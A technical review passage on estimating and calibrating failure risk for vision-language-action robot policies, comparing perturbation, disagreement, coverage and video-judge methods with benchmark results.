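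Römer, Seeliger and colleagues therefore tried replacing the second policy with a copy of the first that had random noise added to its weights. The noisy copy reached a balanced accuracy of 68% and added 29 milliseconds. It needed no extra training and did nearly as well as a trained second policy, which reached 70% when its calculation was cut to the same size.

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Yousung Lee and Dongsoo Har, makes this idea into a method of its own. Lee and Har make four noisy copies of one trained policy. For a weight matrix W with d input columns, each copy uses

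W + (σ/√d) A Bᵀ

where A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers and σ sets the strength of the noise. Two narrow matrices take up much less memory than a full matrix of noise. The changed weights alter the network's internal activations, and through them the planned actions. All five versions start from the same flow-matching noise, so any difference in their plans comes from the weights. The score is the variance of the planned actions across the five versions, averaged over a window of recent steps. If training has firmly settled what to do in a situation, small changes to the weights should make little difference.

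Lee and Har tested the method on π0.5 with 6,000 runs from 12 altered groups of LIBERO-Pro tasks. These are averages over the groups:

| Score | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the weights | 0.866 | 76% |
| Action-chunk entropy | 0.843 | 71% |
| Variance of plans from different flow-matching noise | 0.814 | 71% |
| FIPER's novelty score | 0.736 | 63% |

Changing the weights gave a better ranking than changing the flow-matching noise in all 12 groups. This fits the theory, since different noise mainly produces different valid actions from the same policy, which is aleatoric uncertainty. The method also caught a kind of failure in which the robot's motion looks smooth. In one run, the robot picked up a bowl correctly but put it down where the plate had been in training instead of where the plate was now, and the score crossed the threshold before the run failed. However,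 the AUROC was only 0.64 in the hardest group, where objects had moved.

Lee and Har set the thresholds using successful runs under normal conditions, 50 for each of the four original groups of tasks and 20 on a real robot. But they used failed runs to choose σ. In simulation, they chose 0.6 for π0.5 because it gave the highest AUROC on ordinary LIBERO runs, a few of which had failed. On the real robot, they compared five values on 20 successful and 10 failed runs. The best was 0.1, with an AUROC of 0.75, and at 0.3 the AUROC had already dropped to 0.40, worse than guessing. An engineer who used the value from simulation on the real robot would probably have had a useless alarm, and successful runs alone would not have revealed the problem.

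The noisy copies in the VFD study have a similar weakness. Balanced accuracy stayed at 66% to 68% over a range of noise levels, but fell below 46% when the noise in the vision-language part of the network was too strong. The team found the good range by comparing accuracies, and failed runs are again needed to measure them.

With σ at 0.1, Lee and Har's method reached an AUROC of 0.862 on 50 real runs in which a black cup replaced the green one from training. FIPER's novelty score did better, at 0.948. For a robot with one narrow task, anything unfamiliar may well be a sign that it will fail.

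### Where the policy directs its attention

Attention weights are cheaper still, because the network computes them anyway. They determine how much each part of the input contributes to a planned action. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) measures how widely they spread. If a share aᵢⱼ of the attention of action j goes to input token i, where a token is a small piece of the image or the instruction, the attention entropy of that action is

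Eⱼ = −Σᵢ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ

The entropy is low when the attention falls on a few tokens and high when it falls on many. The entropy rises along an action chunk and then levels off. The first actions attend mainly to the instruction, while later ones attend to scattered parts of the image. The method uses this pattern to choose how many actions of a chunk the robot carries out before replanning.

Deciding how far ahead to trust a plan is different from predicting whether the run will fail. The entropy normally rises along a chunk, so a high value late in a plan is no cause for concern. A risk score would therefore have to compare actions at the same position. Yang and Mokalla, in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested attention as a sign of failure more directly. They compared summaries of π0.5's attention with the confidence of small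 predictors that read the intended movement from its internal activations. The confidence of the predictor for the direction of movement was the strongest signal.

### When disagreement equals error

A theoretical result links disagreement to error rate without using labels. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different random choices. The share of new images on which the two classifiers disagreed was close to the share each one got wrong. They also proved that the two shares are equal, on average over pairs, if the ensemble of all such classifiers is calibrated.

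The reason is short. Suppose that a large set of trained classifiers votes on an image, and a share q_k of them chooses class k. Two classifiers picked at random disagree with probability

1 − Σ q_k²

Calibration here means that, among images where a share q_k of the votes goes to each class k, class k is correct for a share q_k of the images. A classifier drawn at random chooses class k with probability q_k, and that choice is then correct with probability q_k. It is therefore right with probability Σ q_k², so its error rate is also 1 − Σ q_k².

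Suppose the classifiers' votes split 80 to 20 between two classes. If the majority's choice is correct in 80% of such cases, the disagreement rate and the error rate are both 32%. If it is correct in only 60%, the error rate rises to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44%, but the disagreement rate stays at 32% because the votes haven't changed. If all the classifiers make the same mistake every time, the disagreement rate is zero and the error rate is 100%.

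Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the theorem assumes the calibration people want to establish, and that checking this calibration on new data requires labels. They also show that an ensemble's calibration can get worse as disagreement increases. Disagreement may therefore be least reliable as a measure of error in unfamiliar conditions, where people most want to use it.

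This objection shows that the theorem cannot replace labels, though disagreement can still be used for ranking. Shared mistakes are a particular concern with robot policies. Keller and colleagues note that the members of an ensemble often converge to similar functions, and the two policies in VFD start from the same base. In the oily-jar example, both policies would see the same images in either plant, so they would disagree equally often whether 5% or 40% of runs failed.

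### From single actions to whole runs

Even a perfect estimate of the error on single predictions would not give the chance that a run fails. Unlike a classifier's answer, which is either right or wrong, a robot's action often has several acceptable values, and the robot can correct many small deviations later. Whether a run fails depends mostly on the rare action from which the robot can't recover.

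Small errors in the estimated chance of such a rare event at each step become large errors over a run. Suppose a run has 200 steps, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of an unrecoverable mistake. The run succeeds with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. If the chance per step is 2 in 1,000, the probability of success falls to 67%. A confidence score that is off by a tenth of a percentage point at each step is therefore off by 15 points for the run. Real steps also depend on each other, so multiplying their probabilities would give the wrong answer even if each one were exact.

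The policy's confidence in its next movement can also stay high after an irreversible mistake has left the robot almost no chance of success. Zollo and Zemel followed OpenVLA's confidence through whole runs and found that its calibration improved sharply until about halfway, then levelled off or got worse. The difference in confidence between successful and failed runs was usually largest near the middle and narrowed towards the end. An alarm that relies on the most informative stage also has to estimate how far the run has progressed, because nobody knows in advance how long the run will take.

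Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that averaging uncertainty over a run can hide brief spikes. *Tri-Info* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that action entropy can be too low as well as too high when a policy fails. If so, an alarm with only an upper threshold would miss a policy stuck on one action.

A policy may also be confident while doing the wrong task. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) examines 95 runs in which a policy did what its instruction had forbidden. An entropy alarm flagged only 21% of them. Low entropy is unsurprising here, since a policy can have little uncertainty about how to perform a forbidden action.

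Disagreement can also fail to show when a failure is about to happen. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, blocked part of the camera's view, which cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. They tested whether a score could pick out the steps just before the failure within the failed runs. Disagreement between actions had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing. A linear predictor trained on such failures reached 0.972, but only 0.689 when a shaking camera caused the failures.

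## The view that software can label the runs

On this view, calibration does need outcomes, as the example of the two packing plants suggests, but a program can record them. Although a camera can't show whether a jar's surface is oily before the robot lifts it, it can show afterwards whether the jar is in the box or on the floor. A program could label thousands of runs this way with little human effort. Simulators and world models, which predict future camera images, could also reduce the time needed on the real robot.

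Engineers can use machine labels wherever they would use human ones, whether to set an alarm threshold, fit a probability curve or train a predictor, for example by temporal-difference learning. In each case they need to know how often the labels are wrong, which requires human checking.

### Judging videos of finished runs

A vision-language model, which takes in images and text together, can act as the judge of a finished run:

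1. The policy runs as usual, and the engineer stores the video and the failure-risk score.
2. The judge receives the written instruction and frames from the video.
3. It returns a verdict of success or failure, sometimes with a probability.
4. The engineer fits a curve or threshold to the stored scores and the verdicts.

Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, describes an open judge trained on 52,598 recorded attempts. It receives ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any others, then compares the network's scores for the answers "true" and "false" to get a probability of success. Judging 1,000 runs takes about 19 cents' worth of computing. Chen tested it on three sets of runs with known outcomes:

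| Test runs | Number | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a low-cost arm also used in training | 268 | 95.2% (balanced) | 0.993 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| Labs and robot set-ups absent from training | 459 | 78.2% (balanced) | 0.890 | 0.148 | 0.162 |
| Public videos with a clear outcome | 135 | 93.3% | 0.984 | 0.027 | 0.052 |

On the familiar arm, the judge's probabilities are accurate enough to replace labels in many uses. In the new labs, they are still more accurate than a constant forecast, which would have a Brier score of 0.245, but they are often too low. Chen suggests checking the judge against labelled runs in each new setting. Chen left out 65 of the original 200 videos because a human viewer couldn't determine their outcome, which makes the public videos look easier than they were.

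The SO-101 runs came from seven policies, which supports the main economic argument for a judge, that the labels used to train it can serve many policies. But training helped only on the familiar robot, where it raised balanced accuracy from 88.1% to 95.2%. In the new labs, the original model did slightly better than the trained one, with a balanced accuracy of 79.4%.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) found similar results in a broader test, which compared 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 77%. All five judges trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they started from. Accuracy depended mostly on what the judge had to see. Judges did well when success meant that an object had visibly moved, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks, where success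 can depend on whether two parts made contact. Cropping the video to the region that decides the outcome raised the best judge's average by only 2.3 points.

Newer models do better on some of these runs. On ArmnetBench, the collection that supplied Chen's SO-101 runs, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 69% in FailBench, while GPT-6 Astra reached 93% in Chen's test. The studies selected different runs, but the gap is large enough to suggest real progress. But on runs from the labs that were new to RoboJev, GPT-6 Astra reached only 78% and Claude Opus 5.5 74%, both with four frames per run.

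### Simulated runs

A simulator stores the position of every object, so a simple rule, such as checking whether the cup is inside the box, can label each run exactly. The engineer rebuilds the real scene, runs the policy in it many times, applies the rule and fits a threshold or curve to the results. A simulator can produce unsafe situations without endangering anyone, which removes the main objection to calibrating on failures. The 2021 method of Luo and colleagues, which limits missed warnings, uses a simulator in this way, and its limit holds for situations like the simulated ones.

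A real run may not end the same way as its simulated copy. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested how well the two agree in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, using about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They built a 3D model of each object from a single photograph, then compared a robot arm's scores in matching real and simulated trials. The correlation was 0.72 for a policy that put objects on a plate and 0.59 for one that put them in a box.

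Without the hardest of the four starting positions in the box task, the correlation fell to −0.05. The policy did well from the other three positions, and the simulator didn't reproduce the small differences between them. The simulator could therefore identify the hardest position, but it couldn't predict which of the easier trials would fail. A failure-risk score calibrated on such outcomes would have the same weakness.

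### Imagined runs

Estimating how well a robot will do before it acts is an older problem, which roboticists call proficiency self-assessment. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) describes indicators that earlier researchers designed by hand, such as "robot vitals" and "alignment checkers". These could detect declining performance in robots that had direct measurements of quantities like speed and distance from the goal. Designing them took detailed knowledge of the robot, and they don't transfer easily to a policy that works from camera images.

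Mao and colleagues instead use a world model, which forecasts the situation some steps ahead from recent images and actions. A second network, the evaluator, predicts whether the forecast situation is safe, and a calibration curve turns its output into a probability. For a simulated racing car, where "safe" means on the track, calibration reduced one version's ECE from 0.052 to 0.0002 when forecasting 180 steps ahead. For a small physical car at 90 steps, it reduced the same version's ECE only from 0.221 to 0.146.

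These are true probabilities of a future event, but they depend on many labels. The racing car needed 240,000 labelled samples for training and 60,000 each for calibration, validation and testing, which the simulator could provide. For the physical car, people labelled more than 10,000 images, which took five to ten hours.

Labels for real images also don't guarantee that the evaluator can judge forecast ones. It rated 0.4% of unsafe situations as safe on ordinary racing-car images, but 53% on badly distorted forecasts. Mao and colleagues reduced the 53% to 7% without further labels, by adjusting the evaluator until it gave confident and consistent answers to altered copies of each image. They still needed hand-labelled forecasts to measure the problem and check whether the adjustment had worked.

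Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, apply a world model and vision-language models to a robot arm:

1. The policy proposes ten plans.
2. The world model generates the images that each plan should lead to.
3. A vision-language model describes each imagined outcome in words.
4. Another gives each description a probability of matching the user's request, with "none of the above" as an extra option.
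5. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. If one plan remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over.

Step 4 is unreliable without calibration, because the model is often too confident when a request is vague or every plan is bad. Yuan and colleagues therefore collected 80 cases in which a person had marked the correct options. For each case, they subtracted the lowest probability given to any correct option from 1. With a target of 85%, the conformal rule gives 81 × 0.85 = 68.85, so the threshold is the 69th smallest of these values. The remaining options then include all the correct ones in at least 85% of new cases.

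In 20 trials with ambiguous requests to put a cup in a bin, an uncalibrated judge raised the success rate from 35% to 50%, and a calibrated judge that could ask questions raised it to 65%. The calibration was useful, but it took about as many human marks as a conventional calibration set. The guarantee covers the list of options, not the chance of failure, and assumes that the imagined outcomes and their descriptions are correct.

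That assumption can fail at both stages. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares two world models with a simulator on 240 runs by four VLA models. Of the 144 failed runs, the older world model, Ctrl-World, showed 26 as successes, and the new one showed 12. Both were given every action from each run. If a policy had to react to the imagined images instead, errors could build up further.

A judge then has to label the imagined video as a success or a failure. *OSCAR* (2026) uses GPT-5 as the judge. In a preliminary check on 100 real clips, GPT-5 recognised 45 of 50 failures but only 33 of 50 successes. That check doesn't measure its mistakes on imagined clips. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that evidence that world models agree with reality usually concerns a policy's average success, not individual runs. Calibrating a risk score requires the outcomes of individual runs.

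### How label errors distort a calibration

Suppose a policy fails in 10% of its runs, and a judge marks 5% of successes as failures and 20% of failures as successes. In 1,000 runs, the average result is:

| | Marked as success | Marked as failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual successes | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Actual failures | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All runs | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

The apparent failure rate is 12.5%, and only 64% of the runs marked as failures really failed. A judge with the error rates that OSCAR reports for GPT-5 would mark a third of the successes as failures, which would raise the same policy's apparent failure rate to about 40%.

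The errors distort probabilities throughout the scale. Among runs with a true risk r, the share that the first judge marks as failures is

0.05 × (1 − r) + 0.80 × r = 0.05 + 0.75r

A curve fitted to these labels would turn a true risk of 10% into 12.5%, 50% into 42.5% and 90% into 72.5%. The runs stay in the same order, so machine labels can be good enough for ranking even when the probabilities are wrong. Both results assume that the judge's error rates are the same at every level of risk. If it misses more failures among the riskiest runs, the order could change too.

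The judge's errors can also distort alarm thresholds. Of the 875 runs the judge marks as successes, 20 are failures. If an engineer uses 19 marked successes to set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 36% chance that at least one is a failure. Including a failed run can raise the threshold enough that the alarm misses similar failures later. For a policy that fails half the time, about three of the 19 would be failures.

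### Correcting the labels with a small checked sample

People can correct the average failure rate without labelling every run. Prediction-powered inference, which Badithela and colleagues use to combine real and simulated trials, takes the machine's average and adds a correction from a small checked sample:

failure rate ≈ (average machine label, all runs) + (average of human label − machine label, checked runs)

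where a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0. Suppose the judge marks 250 of 2,000 runs as failures, and a person checks 200 of the 2,000 at random. On average, the judge will have marked 25 of those 200 as failures, and the person will find 20. The correction is (20 − 25) / 200, or −2.5 percentage points, which brings the estimate from 12.5% down to 10%.

The sample has to be random. A person who reviewed only the 250 marked failures would find 160 real ones but miss the 40 that the judge had passed, and would put the failure rate at 8%.

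The machine labels save only a modest amount of work. With the 200 human labels alone, the estimate would have a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 2.1 percentage points. Adding the machine labels reduces this to 1.8 points, about what 270 human labels would give alone. Badithela and colleagues found similar savings with simulated trials. Simulation replaced 20% to 25% of the real trials in the two tests with the higher correlations, and none in the test where the correlation was close to zero.

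A slightly worse judge can make the estimate less precise. If it marked 10% of successes as failures instead of 5%, there would be almost as many wrongly marked successes as real failures. The standard error would then be 2.3 points, worse than with human labels alone. Giving the machine labels less weight would avoid this loss of precision, but they would then improve the estimate very little.

The formula corrects an average. An engineer could correct a whole probability scale by applying the formula separately to runs with low, medium and high scores, but each group would need its own checked runs.

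### When the judge and the policy share a blind spot

A random check measures the judge's mistakes only if the person checking can see them and they are common enough to appear in the sample. The judge's most harmful mistakes are on runs that the policy confidently gets wrong.

An extreme case is a labeller that relies on the policy's own behaviour. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) computed labels from how much the policy's successive plans disagreed and how large its movements were, then trained a failure detector on those labels. For the policy π0-FAST, which often failed by swinging its arm around, the detector had an AUROC of 0.76. For π0 it had 0.36, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. π0 often failed by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, which produces consistent plans, so the labels probably marked many of its failures as normal. After people marked when things went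 wrong in 15% of the runs, the AUROC rose to 0.84 for π0 and 0.87 for π0-FAST.

A judge that watches the video has independent evidence, but it can still miss what the policy missed. Navasardyan and colleagues describe a run in which the gripper never closed on a bunch of grapes. From one camera the grapes seemed to be in the gripper, while two others showed them on the table. The judge had all three views but labelled the run a success. A policy that relied on the first view could make the same mistake. Navasardyan and colleagues also found that the judge's reasoning on other runs often included a doubt but still concluded that the run had succeeded.

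Some judges are too strict instead, as GPT-5 was in OSCAR's check and RoboJev was in new labs, so an engineer can't assume which way a judge's errors will go. Error rates may also depend on the policy. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), which asks judges for a more detailed verdict than success or failure, one version of Gemini 3.1 was right on 63% of one policy's runs but only 44% of another's. A correction measured on the first policy might not suit the second.

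Using several judges helps only a little. In FailBench, a vote among the best three judges had a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 76% for the best one alone. On 59 attempts, the same 11 of the 13 judges were wrong. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such attempts would have been less than one. RoboJev's training data may contain such shared errors, because many of its labels came from runs on which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed. Chen notes that agreement doesn't remove mistakes the models share.

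If engineers also use the judge to test the finished alarm, failures that the judge mistakes for successes will count as successes in the test, and the alarm will score better if it doesn't flag them. Recordings of force or sound could reveal some of these failures, since they may show whether a gripper is holding anything. Four of FailBench's sources include such recordings, but all 13 judges used only images and text.

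## Whether an unfamiliar situation is one where the policy fails

Without outcome labels from people or software, a score can measure how unfamiliar a situation is or how much copies of a policy disagree about it, but neither necessarily matches the risk of failure. *EqC* (2026) points out that an adaptable policy may handle an unfamiliar scene without help, and that a run in a familiar scene can still fail because an object slips.

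Römer, Kobras and colleagues, who support novelty scores, acknowledge that recent policies often cope with brief or mild unfamiliarity. They measure novelty in the policy's own embeddings because they expect it to indicate failure better than novelty in the raw images. The link between unfamiliarity and failure has to be measured, and the most thorough attempt is the October 2026 study by Keller and colleagues at Leipzig University. It compares kernel-variance heads, which measure how well the demonstrations cover a situation, with policy disagreement and entropy scores on the same policies.

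### Ranking tasks

Keller and colleagues followed the set-up of Römer, Seeliger and colleagues. They trained SmolVLA on 1,437 demonstrations, which covered 30 other LIBERO tasks but only three of the ten long tasks in the test. They then trained the policy further in rounds, each with five randomly requested demonstrations of the long tasks.

The study tested the policy before the first round and after the tenth, with three runs from each of 50 starting states per task. It did this for three training seeds, meaning separate training runs with different random choices. The resulting 9,000 test runs had known outcomes, which were used only to test the scores.

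The table shows the rank correlation between each score and success rate across the ten tasks. The "input head" is the kernel-variance head that takes camera and instruction embeddings, and the "action head" is the one that takes action embeddings.

| Score | Before added demonstrations | After ten rounds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input head | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Action head | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
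| Velocity-field disagreement (VFD), two policies | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Spread of two policies' plans, treated as a normal distribution | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Action-chunk entropy, one policy | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Number of demonstrations of the task | 0.94 | about 0.70 | 0.82 |

The 95% interval for the input head's average lead over VFD runs from −0.02 to 0.09, so the study doesn't show that either is better.

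The score in the last row depends only on how many demonstrations of each task the policy has trained on, with fewer demonstrations giving a higher score. It ranked the tasks at least as well as every other score, even though it isn't an uncertainty estimate.

Before the added demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 70% to 88% of runs on the three tasks it had practised and almost always failed the other seven. A score that only separated these two groups, giving every task in a group the same value, would already have a rank correlation of 0.80 if no two tasks had the same success rate. The kernel heads and VFD reached 0.83 to 0.86.

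Keller and colleagues found the same pattern across all nine scores they tested. How well a score tracked task success depended almost entirely on how well it tracked the demonstration count. The correlation between these two measures of tracking was above 0.99 before demonstrations were added and 0.94 after ten rounds of additions.

This also explains why entropy did well at first. The policy's plans were more scattered on tasks with no demonstrations, so entropy had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the demonstration count. Once every task had some demonstrations, that correlation fell to 0.21, while VFD's was still 0.82.

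Recognising unpractised tasks is still useful, because a deployed robot may encounter tasks and scenes for which nobody has a count of training examples. But a high correlation across tasks is weak evidence that a score can predict which runs of a particular task will fail.

### Ranking starting positions within a task

After the tenth round, Keller and colleagues measured, for each task, how well the scores separated starting states that led to failure from those that led to success.

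| Score | Failure AUROC within a task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Action head | 0.61 | 0.56 to 0.66 |
| Input head | 0.57 | 0.50 to 0.63 |
| Velocity-field disagreement | 0.55 | 0.51 to 0.60 |
| Spread of two policies' plans | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 |

The entropy scores stayed near or below 0.5. The action head contains some information about which starts are risky, but not enough to decide which individual runs to stop.

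The input head and VFD both flag unpractised tasks, but within a task they mostly flag different starts. Before the added demonstrations, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.81 across all 500 starts but only about 0.26 within tasks.

One possible reason is that the first camera images don't show what makes a start difficult. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues acknowledge that some scenes may "look simple" but be hard for the policy, for example because of complex physical contacts.

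### What chance does to any score

Some of the difficulty comes from the outcomes, which can vary between runs from the same start. Keller and colleagues ran the policy three times from each start, so they could estimate how much of the variation in success was repeatable.

| Where success varied | Before added demonstrations | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Between tasks | 71–76% | 27–37% |
| Between starting states of the same task | 3–7% | 20–25% |
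| Between repeated runs from the same state | about 20% | 44% |

The figure in the last row limits how accurate any score computed before the robot moves can be, however many labels engineers have. After ten rounds, the policies succeeded about half the time, so the variance of the outcomes was about 0.25. Chance accounted for 44% of that, or 0.11. Even a perfect forecast from the starting state would therefore have had a Brier score of about 0.11, compared with 0.25 for always predicting the average. A score computed during the run could do better because it can take slips into account.

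Randomness in outcomes also lowers the best possible AUROC, but it doesn't fully explain the low values within tasks. Suppose the probability of failure varies evenly from 0% to 100% across a task's starts. One third of the variation in outcomes would then be repeatable and two thirds random, about the same mix as within the tasks after ten rounds. A score equal to each start's true risk would have an AUROC of 0.83. The best measured value was 0.61, so under this assumption even the best label-free score achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over random guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.50.

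The same randomness affects labels. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), a real low-cost arm had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. In each of 12 comparisons, Cowling tested the same trained policy twice on the same ten placements of the balls. The outcome changed in 40 of the 120 pairs of runs. If placement had made no difference and every run had been an independent draw, about 44 pairs would be expected to change.

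The starting position had a small effect. In the ten pairs of tests with any successes, a success was followed by another success in 39 of 56 cases (70%), and a failure was followed by a success in 23 of 44 (52%). One label per starting position is therefore weak evidence of that position's risk. A calibration set is useful because it averages over many runs with similar scores.

### Disturbing the scene on purpose

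Standard benchmark starts may be too alike to give a score much to detect. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) examined the 50 standard starts of each task in another LIBERO group, where the robot puts a named object in a basket. In six of the ten tasks, that object starts in exactly the same place every time. In all ten, its starting positions are within 5 millimetres of those in the training demonstrations.

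Keller and colleagues therefore created larger differences themselves. They trained new policies on demonstrations of all ten long tasks, so the policies had practised every task, and then altered the starting scenes. Among other changes, they reworded instructions, dimmed the light, moved a camera or an object, and offset the robot's joints.

Failures were much easier to predict in a mixture of normal starts and 12 kinds of disturbance. The failure AUROC within tasks was 0.79 for the action head, 0.76 for the input head and 0.75 for VFD. The policy succeeded in 79% of undisturbed runs and 58% of disturbed ones. A label-free score can rank risk fairly well when something visible has changed and the change often causes failures.

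In a separate test, Keller and colleagues measured how well each score distinguished disturbed starts from normal ones, and how far each disturbance lowered the policy's success rate. Disturbances that were easier to detect generally lowered the success rate more, with a rank correlation between 0.75 and 0.79 depending on the score.

The exceptions are large, though. The action head detected a blacked-out wrist camera perfectly, and the policy failed every time. But it also detected some other disturbances almost perfectly, and those lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points. It detected some changes to the objects in the scene only moderately well, yet they lowered the success rate by about 40 points. An alarm sensitive enough to catch those changes would probably also interrupt many runs that would have succeeded.

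Nothing in the action head identifies which differences matter for the task. Moving a cup by a few centimetres may barely change an embedding but make the gripper close on empty air. The overall correlation also depends on which disturbances the researchers chose. It would have been lower, for example, if they had added many odd but harmless wordings.

The robot's starting state can matter too. According to *Diffusion ReRoll* (2026), the standard reset for the ten long LIBERO tasks leaves the gripper in a different state from its state at the start of the demonstrations. Under this reset, each of the three methods in the study produced a weak policy in at least one training run. When the gripper started open, as in the demonstrations, all the policies trained with the study's own method did well. The difference is easy to overlook in a camera image, but some of the policies didn't recover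 from it.

### The same unfamiliar scene, different policies

The drop in success rate also depends on the policy. Ide and colleagues moved the target object 4 to 12 centimetres from its usual place and kept only the positions where a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time, to ensure that the task was still possible. The policies π0.5 and X-VLA both succeeded in about 98% of runs from the standard starting positions. From the new positions, π0.5 succeeded in 89.5% of runs and X-VLA in 22.1%.

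A novelty detector that used only the camera images would give both policies the same score. A score based on each policy's own embeddings or disagreements could differ between the policies, but Ide and colleagues did not test such a score.

Unfamiliar wording had similarly uneven effects. Adding two irrelevant words to the end of an instruction, such as "instead presumably", reduced the success rates of two versions of SmolVLA by 32 and 76 percentage points. None of the six other models lost more than 5 points. Keller and colleagues' Leipzig results come only from SmolVLA. Strongly reworded instructions were among the most damaging disturbances they tested, and the policy succeeded in only 13% of those runs. The same scores might predict failure less well on a model that is less affected by unusual wording.

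More training data can make a policy worse in nearby situations. On one task, Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on 200 demonstrations, all from standard starts. Its success rate from those starts stayed at 100%, but from the moved positions it fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. Adding demonstrations would normally lower a coverage score or leave it unchanged.

Cowling's experiments show that a policy can fail even in situations its training demonstrations cover well. Cowling trained π0.5 on the same demonstrations in two ways. The policy trained by adjusting a small set of added weights succeeded in 4 of 110 runs, while the one trained by retraining the whole action-generating part of the model succeeded in 130 of 200. Both methods left the vision-language part unchanged, so a kernel head that read only that part would give the two policies identical scores in every scene, despite their very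 different success rates.

A policy can also learn a failure from its demonstrations. Cowling's recordings began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds long, before the operator moved the arm. A policy trained on them from scratch never started moving in 106 of 110 runs. After Cowling cut the pauses from the recordings and trained again, this happened in 15 of 150 runs. Lighting differences between training and testing also contributed to the failures, but cutting the pauses helped far more. The policy had copied the pause at the start of a run, which was one of the situations its demonstrations covered best.

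### Deciding when to ask for help

The best argument for coverage scores is that they can improve decisions without giving an exact chance of failure. To test this, Keller and colleagues trained a stronger policy on demonstrations of all 40 tasks to stand in for a human helper. The stronger policy succeeded in 78% to 81% of runs on the ten long tasks. The original policy succeeded in 24% before the added demonstrations and about 50% after ten rounds.

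In the test, the robot hands the starts with the highest scores to the helper. Handing over start i raises expected success by sᵢ − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the policy's success rate from that start and sᵢ is the helper's. For each score, Keller and colleagues compared the resulting selection of starts with a random selection and with the best selection possible in hindsight. On their scale, 0 is the random selection and 1 is the best in hindsight.

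| How the starts are ranked | All starts together | Within tasks, after ten rounds | Within tasks, disturbed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action head | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Input head | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Velocity-field disagreement | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Number of demonstrations | 0.52 | – | – |
| Outcome of one earlier run by each policy | – | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Across all starts, averaged over the tests before the added demonstrations and after ten rounds, the scores achieved about half the possible gain. With the action head, the robot could handle 30% of the starts itself while overall success stayed within two percentage points of the helper's. With VFD, it could handle 21%. But the demonstration count again did just as well, at 32%, so most of this benefit also came from recognising unpractised tasks.

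The last row of the table compares the scores with actual outcomes. Keller and colleagues ranked the starts by how much better the helper had done than the policy in one run each, then tested that ranking on the remaining runs. The single-run ranking was more useful than any label-free score on standard starts, but the label-free scores were about twice as useful as that ranking in the disturbed scenes. This is the study's best evidence that label-free scores can replace some labels, since a visible disturbance was more informative than one noisy result.

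The comparison favours the scores in one respect, because the helper had trained on the same kinds of disturbance. Help is worthwhile only if the helper can do better than the policy, so even a perfectly calibrated probability of failure would not be enough to decide when to call for it. When the wrist camera was black, the helper succeeded in 50% of runs and the policy in none. But a moved camera hurt both about equally, and when something partly hid the target object, the helper did 9 points worse than the policy. The helper started each task from the beginning, so the results don't show how well a person could take over halfway through.

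Coverage scores can also help decide which demonstrations to collect. After 75 requests, a policy trained on randomly chosen demonstrations succeeded in 54.7% of runs. Choosing them with the input head raised this to 65.7%, while the action head and VFD each reached about 62%. Some of this gain may have come from avoiding repeats. Requests chosen with the kernel heads never repeated a demonstration already in the training set, while on average only 46 of the 75 random requests produced a new one.

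Römer, Seeliger and colleagues reached an average success rate of 47% on three real-robot tasks with 150 demonstrations chosen using VFD, compared with 39% for the best alternative. These scores are well suited to choosing demonstrations, because a demonstration in a poorly covered situation can teach the policy something even if the policy would have succeeded there anyway.

All these uses depend on ranking. Keller and colleagues also scored disturbances that began during a run, but they did not establish an acceptable false-alarm rate for whole runs or show that the scores gave warning before a failure. They also state that their "task-level calibration" measures correlation with success, not calibrated probabilities of failure.

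## How many labelled runs are needed and whether a calibration carries over

The case for avoiding labelled runs depends on how many a calibration needs and how long it stays valid. Collecting fifty is little work for a robot that will do the same job for a year, but it becomes a burden if engineers have to repeat it whenever someone moves a camera or retrains the policy.

Published calibration sets range from 19 to 1,203 runs, partly because researchers use them to fit different things. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang et al., 2026) tuned a score built from a policy's action probabilities. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati et al., 2026) set alarm thresholds with the help of deliberately altered scenes. The table compares these sets with others.

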